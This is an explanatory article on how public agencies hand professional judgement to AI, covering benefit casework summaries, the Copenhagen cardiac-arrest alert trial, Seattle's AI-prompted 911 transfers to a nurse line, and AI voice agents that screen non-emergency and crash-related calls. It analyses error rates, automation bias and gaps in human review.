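# Delegating professional judgement to generative AI in emergency dispatch, public casework and policy drafting

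## What professional judgement is and how software can take it over

Generative AI is software that produces new text, speech or images from a prompt, which is a question or instruction from a user or another program. Public agencies began adopting it in earnest after chatbots reached the public in late 2022. They now use it to answer and sort emergency calls, summarise asylum interviews, write social work records, recommend rulings on benefit appeals and draft regulations. Trained officials used to do this work, and nearly every agency using the software says that a trained person still makes the decision.

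An official can sign a ruling, as that assurance promises, without having made the judgement behind it. The official may have weighed the evidence, or may have read four lines of machine-written text about evidence that nobody has looked at. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what the official was judging and what happens to the material before the official sees it.

### What the rules leave open

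Professional judgement is a trained official's weighing of facts, rules and circumstances where the rules alone do not settle the case. Dispatchers, who take calls in an emergency centre, send help, or do both, usually work from a script. The script may tell them to ask whether the patient is breathing, but if the caller answers "sort of", the dispatcher has to work out from the background noise whether the patient is snoring or gasping the way people do when the heart has stopped. Much of the job is triage, sorting calls or patients by urgency, and the error dispatchers fear most is undertriage, rating a case as less urgent than it is.

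Caseworkers assess or decide individual cases, such as claims for asylum, benefits or social care. If an asylum applicant gives two different dates for the same arrest, the caseworker must decide whether the discrepancy suggests a lie, a faulty memory or an interpreter's error. Policy officials also use judgement, but in drafting rules rather than deciding individual cases. When a statute obliges them to require "reasonable" precautions, they decide what counts as reasonable. They also decide which of several thousand objections to a draft justify changing the text.

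The classic account of such work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* by the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). It groups together teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky argued that these workers decide so much that their decisions and routines in effect become public policy, whatever the legislature intended. Dispatchers and caseworkers fit this description well, but policy drafters fit it less well because they seldom meet the people they affect.

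According to Lipsky, caseloads are too large for individual attention, so workers process people in batches, at best fairly and at worst by stereotype and favouritism. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published the book, lists "rubberstamping" applications among the habits the book describes. Any comparison with software should take into account that the official it assists or displaces often had too many cases and too little time to read each file. Lipsky saw further automation as one way for governments to respond, but thought that society was not ready to leave decisions about people to machines.

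### From the street to the system

Some agencies had already begun this change. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it through two Dutch examples, student grants and speeding fines. Grant officers once knew most of their students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

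Computers came into the grants office in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Printing decisions from a template required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard way of assessing applications, which required standard forms. By the early 1980s officers still bore formal responsibility for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of office a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases from beginning to end, and a person opens the file only if the citizen objects. Speeding fines also became more automated in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Cameras and fixed penalties removed both choices.

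Discretion in these agencies passed to the people who designed the systems, because they had to turn the statute into a decision tree and settle what its vague terms meant. The administrative court later rejected one of their choices, about students' travel expenses. Not every profession changed as the grants office did. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, Evans and Harris took up the dispute over whether discretion survives in social work and concluded that claims of its death were exaggerated.

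Bovens and Zouridis observed that a law built on if/then rules translates easily into software, while a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh does not. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would ever be automated as the grants office was. Generative AI weakens the barrier posed by the second kind of law, because it can process an hour of rambling interview as it stands, and nobody has to convert the law into a decision tree first. The designers still have discretion, since they word the prompt and choose the template's headings, but they write no rule for which sentences of the interview reach the summary.

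### How a language model writes

Most of these systems use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The program picks one, usually among the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the training text. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions.

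To summarise an interview, a program puts the transcript in the prompt with an instruction, such as to give the claimant's reasons for leaving work in 200 words. The model continues with text of the kind that would follow such a request. Drafting works the same way, with a template and some facts in the prompt. When an official asks a question, the answer may come from patterns the model learned in training, or a search tool may first find relevant documents and add them to the prompt. The basic versions of these processes have no separate step that lists the facts in the source and checks each one against the output, though developers can add one.

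A hallucination is content that a generative model invents and presents as fact. Hallucinations arise because models generate probable sentences, and the most probable sentence is usually, but not always, true. It can be false where the source omits something, is garbled or describes something unusual. For example, summaries of interviews about lost jobs nearly always give the date the job ended, so a model is likely to include a date even if the claimant never mentioned one.

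Omissions have a different cause. The model selects what to include based on the prompt and what similar summaries tend to contain, but a case can depend on a remark that hardly any other case contains. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a careful reader may query an invented date but cannot tell from the summary that a remark is missing. Newer models make fewer errors of both kinds, which is good for most claimants but also gives officials less reason to check for them.

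Older government systems did narrower tasks. A classifier assigns an input to a category, such as "probable cardiac arrest", and writes no text. A risk score is a number, such as the estimated chance that a child will enter care. Some systems only did arithmetic. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the courts found illegal, averaged people's incomes to calculate debts they supposedly owed to the welfare system. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) describes it as the clearest example of how not to automate public functions.

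Unlike these systems, generative AI can create new content, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. This difference matters to officials in two practical ways. First, an evaluator can test a classifier by counting how many of the calls it labelled as cardiac arrests really were, and how many arrests it missed, but a summary has no single right version, so checking it requires reading the source. Second, a dispatcher can still hear the call that a classifier has labelled, whereas a summary tends to replace the transcript.

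### One benefits claim in four stages

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model of automation in 2000 that helps locate this effect. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The model rates the choice stage on a ten-step scale, from no machine help to a machine that acts and ignores the human. Near the middle, the machine carries out its suggestion if the human approves. One step up, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

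In an invented case, a benefit rule suspends payments for 13 weeks if a claimant left a job without "good cause", a phrase the statute does not define. A warehouse worker who has resigned applies for the benefit. In a 40-minute interview, she talks mostly about her employer's decision to move her to night shifts. She mentions in passing that her mother had a stroke in the spring and cannot be alone at night.

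At the first stage, software transcribes the interview and fetches the employer's form, on which someone has ticked "resigned". At the second, an LLM condenses the material into a paragraph, which includes the accurate sentence "The claimant resigned because she found a change in her shift pattern unsuitable." At the third, a caseworker who did not conduct the interview and has twelve minutes for the file reads the paragraph, finds no good cause and refuses the claim. At the fourth, the claimant receives a letter and her payment stops.

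A person made the choice freely, with no recommendation from the software. But she never saw the hardest question in the file, whether caring for a sick parent amounts to good cause, because the summary paragraph written at the second stage left out the mother's stroke. An agency that describes its software as "only summarising" may be right about the stage at which the software works and still mislead people about its influence on the result.

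A human note-taker might also have left out the mother, and an exhausted caseworker with the full transcript might have skimmed past her. This is a reason to measure software against what officials really do. But a note-taker in the room can ask what happens to the mother at night. Colleagues also differ in what they miss, whereas one model with one prompt may miss the same kind of remark in every file in the country.

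### Support, delegation and the person in between

In decision support, the official forms a view of the case, using the software's output as one input. In delegation, the output settles a question that the official would otherwise have judged, regardless of who signs the decision. The same product can be used either way. If the caseworker had conducted the interview herself, the paragraph would have served as a reminder of the conversation. But for a colleague who knows the claimant only through the paragraph, it determines which facts are available.

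"Human in the loop" describes a design in which a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. That review can be thorough or minimal. The Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s were in the loop, even though they only pressed a button.

Review can become a formality partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Zerilli and colleagues report that the problem seems to get worse as automation improves and that it affects experts as much as novices, though they found little research on it in public administration. A British official who defers to software without thinking also probably breaches the rules against giving away a statutory discretion. The caseworker in the benefits case need not have had this bias, since nothing on her screen contradicted the summary. A sceptical official would have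 seen the same paragraph, and training in scepticism would have helped only if it had led her to check the transcript.

Officials can also make the opposite error, under-reliance, by ignoring machine output that is correct, as when a dispatcher dismisses an accurate warning of cardiac arrest. Where a system performs much better than people, Zerilli and colleagues would bar people from interfering with its output at all, because their corrections make results worse. This advice is sound when someone can later verify the answer, such as whether a heart had stopped, but it gives little guidance on "good cause", where no later event shows who was right.

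Governments have to draw this line in practice. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US agencies to list their AI uses every year and flag the risky ones, under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the test for flagging changed from AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, under the Biden administration, to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for them, under the Trump administration. Among the uses Brookings could match across the two years, agencies had downgraded 32, more than half of them because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, objects in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that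 a principal basis is hard to identify when software informs a person, and that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process. The newer test would probably miss the summary in the benefits case, which the older one would probably have caught.

It is more useful to assess any such system by what the person still sees, decides and has time to check. The person may see the live call, the recording or the full transcript, or only the system's output. What they decide depends on which questions are still open when they receive that output. A caseworker with 12 minutes cannot check a summary against a 40-minute interview, even if the manual requires it.

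### How widely agencies use it

GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 US federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Some 61 percent were for internal support, such as writing and summarising, and more than half had not got past development. Such counts miss much of the everyday use because OMB lets agencies consolidate their reporting of common commercial products. More than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to a senior budget official quoted by FedScoop. In a British survey reported in Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*, 57 percent of staff at the science and technology department said that AI saved them an hour or more a week, compared with about 22 percent at the tax and benefits departments, which handle claims and payments on a large scale.

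## AI that listens to medical emergency calls in Copenhagen and Seattle

In Copenhagen and later in Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to live emergency medical calls and shown advice on the dispatcher's screen. Speech recognition turns the conversation into text. A classifier then estimates, for example, how likely a cardiac arrest is, and updates the estimate during the call. If the estimate passes a threshold, the dispatcher sees a message and can act on it or carry on.

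The software composes no new text, so it is not generative AI in the strict sense. Commentary on Seattle sometimes assumes otherwise. Bender and Muldowney (2026) ask in the subheading of *In Seattle, 911 Uses "AI" to Process Your Calls* whether "the LLM" will decide if a caller needs an ambulance. Even so, Copenhagen provides the best-measured case of dispatchers receiving machine advice during a live call, because it tested the software in a randomised trial. The case also isolates the effect of advice, because the dispatcher still hears the whole call.

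### The Copenhagen trial

When a person's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description before telling the caller to start chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency medical service takes about 130,000 calls a year from a population of 1.8 million, and its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. An earlier study of past calls had found that a machine-learning classifier caught more cardiac arrests than these dispatchers did. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the classifier would help them on live calls.

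From September 2018 to December 2019, the classifier recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. It processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls because its servers were too small for the load and were often down. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, and a random number program split 5,242 of these between two arms. In one arm, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. In the other arm, the system recorded the alert without showing it. The researchers then removed 4,588 calls, mostly because the national registry showed no cardiac arrest, and compared how dispatchers had handled the remaining 654.

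| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the software's alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 2.6 percentage point gap in recognition may be due to chance, since the counts are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly seven points.

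Across all the calls it processed, the classifier flagged 85.0 percent of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. But it also wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the calls that did not involve an arrest, compared with 0.4 percent for dispatchers. Because fewer than one call in a hundred involved an arrest, the classifier's wrong flags, more than 4,000 in total, outnumbered its correct ones by over four to one. In the arm where dispatchers saw alerts, 82 percent of the alerts were false.

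Blomberg and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both arms. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 cardiac arrests that they missed, 22 in one arm and 32 in the other. The service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, a rise of 2.7 percent, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

### Why the alerts changed so little

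Part of the explanation is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial compared only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of those unaided, against 77.5 percent of arrests in general. When a call contained enough information for the software to detect an arrest, the dispatcher could usually detect it too. The researchers had planned the trial around a ten-point difference, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study. But even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. The result is good evidence against a large benefit, but a small one remains possible.

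The false alarms probably mattered as well. Four out of five alerts were for patients who were not in cardiac arrest, whereas dispatchers who decided on their own that a heart had stopped were right more than half the time. It was therefore reasonable for dispatchers who saw an alert to ask one more question about the patient's breathing before sending a physician. The timings fit this explanation. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see it.

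Blomberg and colleagues put more weight on the dispatchers' failure to comply, and say that in hindsight they should have trained the dispatchers more. Whether dispatchers should comply depends on how the service weighs one missed arrest against 28 unnecessary urgent responses, and the service should decide that, not a nurse in the middle of a call. Zerilli and colleagues advise stopping people from overriding software that is much better than they are, which here would mean sending a crew on every alert. But Copenhagen's software was better than the dispatchers at catching arrests and worse at ruling them out, so the advice does not settle whether they should comply. The dispatchers under-relied on the software, though this was partly defensible.

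Two features of the design limit what the trial can show. The same dispatchers worked in both arms, so they could have applied what they learned from visible alerts to calls where alerts were hidden, which would have narrowed the difference between the arms. The comparison also excluded arrests that the software had missed, so it could not detect whether dispatchers took the absence of an alert as a sign that the heart was beating. The classifier missed 15 percent of arrests. Copenhagen's dispatchers had good reason not to rely on the absence of an alert, since they never knew whether the software was running or whether the trial was hiding an alert. Dispatchers with a more reliable system might be less cautious.

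The classifier is at least eight years old, so its error rates are weak evidence of what current software could do. Dispatchers' responses to an alert that is usually wrong have probably changed less than the software has.

### Seattle's nurse line and its prompts

Michael Sayre, a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, is also medical director of the Seattle Fire Department, whose dispatchers handle the city's medical 911 calls. The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019. The department says it first used the AI only on completed calls, to check that dispatchers had asked the right questions. In December 2023 it turned on live prompts that flag callers who may not need an ambulance immediately. Few residents probably knew about the prompts before June 2026, when Beekman's (2026) Seattle Times investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, described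 them.

The prompts suggest transferring the caller to nurses at a call centre in Texas. The parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), Seattle's private ambulance contractor, has run this nurse line since February 2022. The nurses can give advice, arrange a remote consultation, book an Uber to a clinic or hospital, or order an ambulance. AMR counted about 7,400 transfers in 2024, and 14 percent of them ended in a ride-share trip to an emergency room, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026). The Seattle Fire Department received 197,926 calls of all kinds in 2025, according to the City of Seattle's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire medical and rescue responses* (2026).

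Beekman reported in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that most callers to the nurse line still go to hospital by ambulance, although the line is for minor problems. AMR normally has to pay a penalty when its ambulances arrive late. In 2022 its penalties for arrivals later than 11.5 minutes came to $1.4 million, according to Steen (2026) in *Gun violence "crisis" prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*. That year the department changed the contract to exempt ambulances ordered by a nurse from the time standards, and the city no longer tracks how long those patients wait. When a dispatcher accepts a prompt to transfer a caller to the nurse line, any wait for an ambulance the nurse orders therefore goes untracked.

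A transfer to the nurse line went badly in 2022, before the live AI prompts existed. Pamela Hogan, who was 71, called 911, and a dispatcher transferred her to the line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling back several times, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she never received care. Both denied the allegations, partly because it is unclear when she died and whether the wait killed her. AMR settled in the summer of 2026, but the contract terms that allowed the wait still apply.

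The lawsuit and the prompts are easy to conflate because they appear in the same news stories. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, conflates them and says that the AI contributed to a wrongful death lawsuit.

According to the department, dispatchers remain in charge. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September 2026 that the software can show a message based on the caller's words, pace and tone, and that the dispatcher decides whether to transfer the call (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Assistant chief Chris Lombard says dispatchers who ignore the prompts face no penalty. Emily Brice of the nonprofit Northwest Health Law Advocates considers this important because an incentive to agree with the AI could erode human control.

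After the prompts began, dispatchers transferred more callers to the nurse line. In a Corti press release in 2024, Sayre credited real-time prompting with a 50 percent increase in transfers. In May 2026 a department spokesperson told Beekman that the increase was actually 32 percent. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would reduce the differences in how often dispatchers used the nurse line, but he told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. He still thought the department had shown the system could work, and said the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls.

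### Two readings of the 32 percent

The increase may mean that dispatchers now use the protocol better. Before the prompts, they may have sent ambulances to callers who qualified for the nurse line, out of habit or because they forgot about it, and the software reminded them. This is roughly the official view, and a Corti spokesperson says the increase was in line with the department's protocols. Alternatively, the prompts may have changed the dispatchers' judgement. A dispatcher who would once have kept a doubtful call, perhaps because the caller sounded frightened, may now transfer it because of the prompt.

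If the prompts only corrected oversights, dispatchers who had rarely used the nurse line should have increased their transfers most, bringing their rates closer to their colleagues'. Sayre reports that consistency did not improve, which is evidence against this simple version of the official view but does not prove the alternative. Rates could also have stayed apart if everyone's rose, or if mainly the dispatchers who already liked the nurse line followed the prompts.

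Compliance with the protocol does not settle the question either. As Scoggins describes the system, a dispatcher is free to keep a call that the software has flagged. A transfer can therefore follow the protocol even if the same dispatcher would not have made it without the prompt. The department relied on the dispatcher's judgement in the first place for borderline calls like these.

Some of the increase may be unrelated to the software. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, and dispatchers may still have been getting used to it. Scoggins also describes a rapidly rising call load in KIRO 7's *'Humans must be in the loop'* (2026). In Copenhagen, the hidden alerts showed what dispatchers did without advice during the same months. The department has published no such comparison for Seattle.

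The best test would be to check what happened to the extra callers. If the 32 percent increase is from 2023 to 2024, about 1,800 of the 7,400 transfers in 2024 were additional, or roughly five a day. If the nurses sent ambulances to these callers no more often than to earlier ones, and few of them became seriously ill, the official view would look right. If a larger share needed an ambulance, the prompts probably led dispatchers to transfer people they should have kept. AMR must hold some of these records, since it can count the ride-share trips, but the city does not collect data on how long patients wait for the ambulances that nurses order.

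On the evidence so far, a shift in judgement is at least as plausible as better use of the protocol. Seattle's prompts are also easier to accept than Copenhagen's alerts were, because accepting an alert meant committing an ambulance and a physician, whereas accepting a prompt can keep an ambulance free when few are available. Dispatchers in Copenhagen had some chance of hearing from the crew when an alert was wrong. Those in Seattle have little chance to learn which prompts were mistaken, because the caller leaves the system on transfer. Seattle's errors are also more dangerous, since a wrong transfer undertriages the caller, while a false alarm in Copenhagen took up some of a crew's time.

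The department could answer much of this by hiding a random share of the prompts for several months, as Sayre and his co-authors did in Copenhagen. Clinicians could then review the transferred calls without knowing which had come with a prompt.

### What Seattle reviewed

A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The live prompts never had this review, although other equipment in the same department has had public scrutiny. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), written for the city auditor, examined the department's older dispatch software, which recommends which vehicles to send. In 2026 the department sought approval from the council and mayor for equipment that would give crews an aerial view of fires and rescues. It would have used this equipment 2,589 times in 2025, according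 to the City of Seattle, whereas Corti's software listens to every medical call.

Nobody tells callers that software is listening, and in June 2026 the department's website did not mention it. Corti advertised its work in Seattle, and the local news site The Urbanist listed Corti among the city's completed AI pilots, but described its task as audio analysis of non-emergency calls. A resident phoning 911 with chest pain would probably not have realised that this description referred to calls like theirs.

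In 2019, long before the prompts began, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that experimenting with AI on medical calls posed equity risks, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce those risks, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently almost nothing came of her recommendations. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race.

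The classifier relies on speech recognition, which may mistranscribe callers with strong accents. The AI may then fail to suggest the nurse line, and the caller gets an ambulance as before. But it may also miss the one phrase that showed the call was serious. Slurred speech is a particular problem because it can come from a lasting disability or be the first sign of a stroke. The department would have to compare prompts and outcomes across groups of callers to find out which errors are more common. In May 2026 it had no figures to share on how the AI affected outcomes for callers in general.

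The council's public safety committee questioned fire officials on 8 September 2026. Councilmember Rob Saka stressed that humans must be kept in the loop, and Scoggins assured the committee that they were. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, was more concerned about what happens after the transfer. Steen reports that a presenter said of a diverted call, "It's gone". Steen also gives an estimate of 9,000 diverted calls, probably in a single year given AMR's count for 2024. A dispatcher's approval of each transfer does not help a patient whose condition worsens three hours later while waiting for an ambulance that the city is not tracking.

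Kettle wants the city to track these waits and consider setting time limits. Officials agreed to look at tracking when the contract next comes up for renewal. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to consent to any earlier change. Scoggins told Beekman that officials had not asked about an earlier change but could.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington is evaluating how effective the prompts are, but did not immediately give details. Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026) describes a data system, developed with the university's medical school, that links dispatch records to medical outcomes and could provide some of what a thorough evaluation needs. The evaluators would probably also need AMR's records to follow a patient whom a nurse in Texas has sent to hospital by Uber. The mayor's office has separately promised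 a framework for reassessing AI uses the city previously authorised.

The department has been more open about its latest Corti product, a note-taking app for paramedics that does use an LLM. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, describes a pilot of at least six months. The app transcribes the conversation with the patient, the paramedic corrects the transcript, and the LLM extracts medical details into a template. The paramedic then checks these details and pastes them into the patient's record. Crews tell patients about the transcription when they can, and patients may refuse it. According to the assessment, both the transcription and the LLM may introduce errors. But the paramedic was present for the conversation and also takes notes by hand, so the app is close to decision support as long as there is time to check its output.

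The assessment covers the software that helps write up paramedics' visits, but the city has published no review of the software behind the 911 prompts, which influences whether those visits happen. In November, when the 2019 memo became public, experts called on the department to suspend its use of AI on 911 calls until it had completed a public evaluation. By then, the 911 agencies in nearby Snohomish and Kitsap counties were using AI voice agents to answer their non-emergency lines.

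## AI voice agents that answer calls to emergency centres

An AI voice agent answers the phone, asks the questions and decides whether a dispatcher needs to hear the caller. In Copenhagen and Seattle, by contrast, a dispatcher hears every medical call while the software listens. Most agencies use voice agents on their non-emergency line, a separate number for noise complaints, badly parked cars and thefts that are already over. New Orleans also uses one on 911, under a narrow rule about car crashes.

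More police forces and dispatch centres are adopting AI for non-emergency calls. Boulder's police chose an agent called Ashley for their non-emergency line (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Westcomm, a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts, planned to introduce AI on non-emergency calls in phases (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). In Canada, an agent answers a police line that receives about 300,000 calls a year (Peel Regional Police, *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling*).

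### From greeting to record

Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, published by Arlington County, Virginia, describes such a call in unusual detail (a PSAP is a centre that answers 911 calls). The greeting tells callers that they have reached the non-emergency line and should hang up and dial 911 in an emergency. The system then asks why they are calling and compares the answer with lists of phrases that the county built from about 30 days of callers' answers. If the answer matches the list for storm damage, the system asks whether the call is about a storm. Callers who say no go to a call-taker, while those who say yes can accept a text message with a link to a reporting page, after which the system thanks them and disconnects. Callers can opt out at several points and join the queue for a person.

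That system, which dates from 2023, resembles a classifier with scripted replies more than generative AI. Newer agents, such as Ava from the Seattle startup Aurelian, hold a conversation. Ava answers non-emergency calls in Snohomish and Kitsap counties. In a demonstration call described by KIRO 7 (2026), a woman reports that someone broke into her car and stole her purse. Without a dispatcher's involvement, Ava asks where it happened and what the contents were worth, checks her phone number and texts her a link to the online police report.

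If the police may need to act, the agent leaves a record for a person to read. The Snohomish agency's *Aurelian Primer* (SNO911, 2024) describes a digital "card" with the caller's details and a full transcript. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports a test call that a reporter made about a car parked in a fire lane. Ava asked questions for about three minutes and said that a dispatcher would review the call and follow up if needed. A person still decides what to do, but only after the caller has hung up, when it is harder to ask another question.

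El Paso County, Texas, planned to start using a bot for non-emergency calls in September 2025. Scott Calderwood, who directs the county's 911 district, says in Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says* that a person will read the bot's summary and allocate the response, cutting the time a report takes from 15 or 20 minutes to less than five. The dispatcher is then in much the same position as the caseworker who knew a benefit claimant only through a paragraph. The dispatcher saves time by not having the conversation, and would lose most of that time by going back to the recording to check the summary.

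### Deciding what counts as an emergency

Fairfax County (2025) described a one-day test of an AI system as limited to calls that needed no police, fire or ambulance response. Deciding whether a call needs a response is triage, just as it is on 911, and on non-emergency lines the AI agent usually makes that decision. For example, a man who rings to complain about shouting next door may be hearing a party or an assault. A dispatcher would ask him what the voices are saying and whether anyone sounds hurt.

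Callers first make this judgement themselves when they choose which number to dial, and they often get it wrong. Ava went live in Snohomish in late 2024, on the day of a violent windstorm. The non-emergency line received about 2,500 calls in 48 hours, three times the normal number, and Ava transferred 149 of them as potential emergencies. One was from a woman whose husband was trapped in a chair lift between floors. FOX 13 Seattle reports that Ava identified the risk because the woman mentioned that he had a health condition. A good dispatcher would have asked about his health if she had not mentioned it, but the example does not show whether Ava would have.

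Agencies describe their transfer rules in different ways:

- In Port Angeles, Washington, the agent listens for keywords that suggest crime or violence and for changes in the caller's voice, according to Daily Dispatch. The deputy police director, Karl Hatton, says it transfers at once if it detects a current threat to life or property.
- At the centre in Oregon's Willamette Valley that Salem's fire department runs, a gunshot in the background triggers a transfer, and so does saying "dispatcher" three times. Brian Carrara, an assistant fire chief, adds that the agent can hear anxiety and will ask about it (Norcross (2026), in *Have a non-emergency?*).
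- In Kitsap's demonstration, Ava transfers a caller who says "I think I'm following a drunk driver."
- In Sparks, Nevada, dispatchers helped write the transfer rules, and the police tested them for four months, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*.

Gunshots and words like "drunk driver" are easy to recognise as signs of an emergency. Keyword rules are not enough, because the woman with the stolen purse was also reporting a crime and Ava rightly sent her a link. The agent has to use context, and no dispatcher wrote down how much weight to give each remark. It is most likely to fail with a calm caller who does not know that there is an emergency, such as a daughter who asks for a routine welfare check because her father "sounded a bit muddled" on the phone. Dispatchers miss such calls too, but they have taken calls about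 strokes before and can follow a hunch.

An AI voice agent that transfers every caller to a person can still decide which callers are answered first. In San Diego, the software asks people why they are calling and may move someone whose car was broken into ahead of callers asking about gun permits, according to Government Technology.

*Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reports that 2,920 calls in Monterey County, California, ended without a call-taker in a single month. The software alone decided whether those calls were emergencies, so this was delegation even if its decisions were usually right. NTIA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, nevertheless describe AI in emergency centres generally as decision support.

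### The New Orleans crash rule

A crash on a busy road may prompt dozens of 911 calls. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs 911 in New Orleans, uses Carbyne's software to handle the duplicates. The Shreveport Times' *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026) initially presented the tool as new and under test. The updated article, Tyler's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), reports that the district has used it for two years, mainly for crashes. In 2024 the district's director, Karl Fasold, told NTIA that centres commonly begin with non-emergency calls, but New Orleans had begun with 911 calls about crashes.

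The tool takes a call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a reported crash that responders already know about. It tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. After a "yes", the AI says that the centre knows about the accident, tells callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says that others may hang up. The system records the audio and logs the call in every case.

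A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.5 hectares, which is several city blocks. A man whose wife collapses in an apartment 150 metres from the crash might dial 911 while all the operators are busy. A machine then asks him about an accident he may not have noticed. If he says no, shouts that she is not breathing or says nothing, he goes back to the queue. He would have had to wait anyway, so he loses only a few seconds if he keeps his place, though the district does not say in its explanation whether he does. He may even gain time, because people ahead of him who were calling about the crash have hung up. However, the rule as described does not move him ahead of anyone, even if he has said that his wife is not breathing.

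A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. A driver who sees a second collision around the corner may think the question refers to that one, hear that the centre knows about it and hang up. A dispatcher would probably have asked what the driver could see and realised that there were two crashes. A bystander who notices smoke coming from an engine may also not realise that the centre doesn't know about it.

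Under this rule, the software only has to match a location and recognise one word. The district decided in advance that a witness with nothing to add does not need a dispatcher, and each witness decides whether they have anything to add. Most of the software's mistakes are also fairly harmless. Tyler warns that AI may misunderstand people with strong accents, but a caller whose "yes" the software fails to recognise goes back to the queue. On a line where the agent asks open questions, the same failure could end with a text message and a disconnected call.

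The district's statement that the AI will not handle emergency calls and will only direct them to a dispatcher is not quite right. A witness who says "yes" and hangs up has made a 911 call that no dispatcher answered. The district calls the tool a success but does not appear to have published how many callers hung up, how many called back or whether any were reporting something else, although it could find this out from its recordings.

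### Calls diverted and emergencies missed

The figures that agencies do publish mostly show how much work the agent took from staff.

| Place | Period | Calls the AI answered or diverted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, Washington | Since late 2024 | More than 220,000 answered | KIRO 7 |
| Willamette Valley, Oregon | First month of a 2026 pilot | 60.7% handled, against a target of 40% | Norcross |
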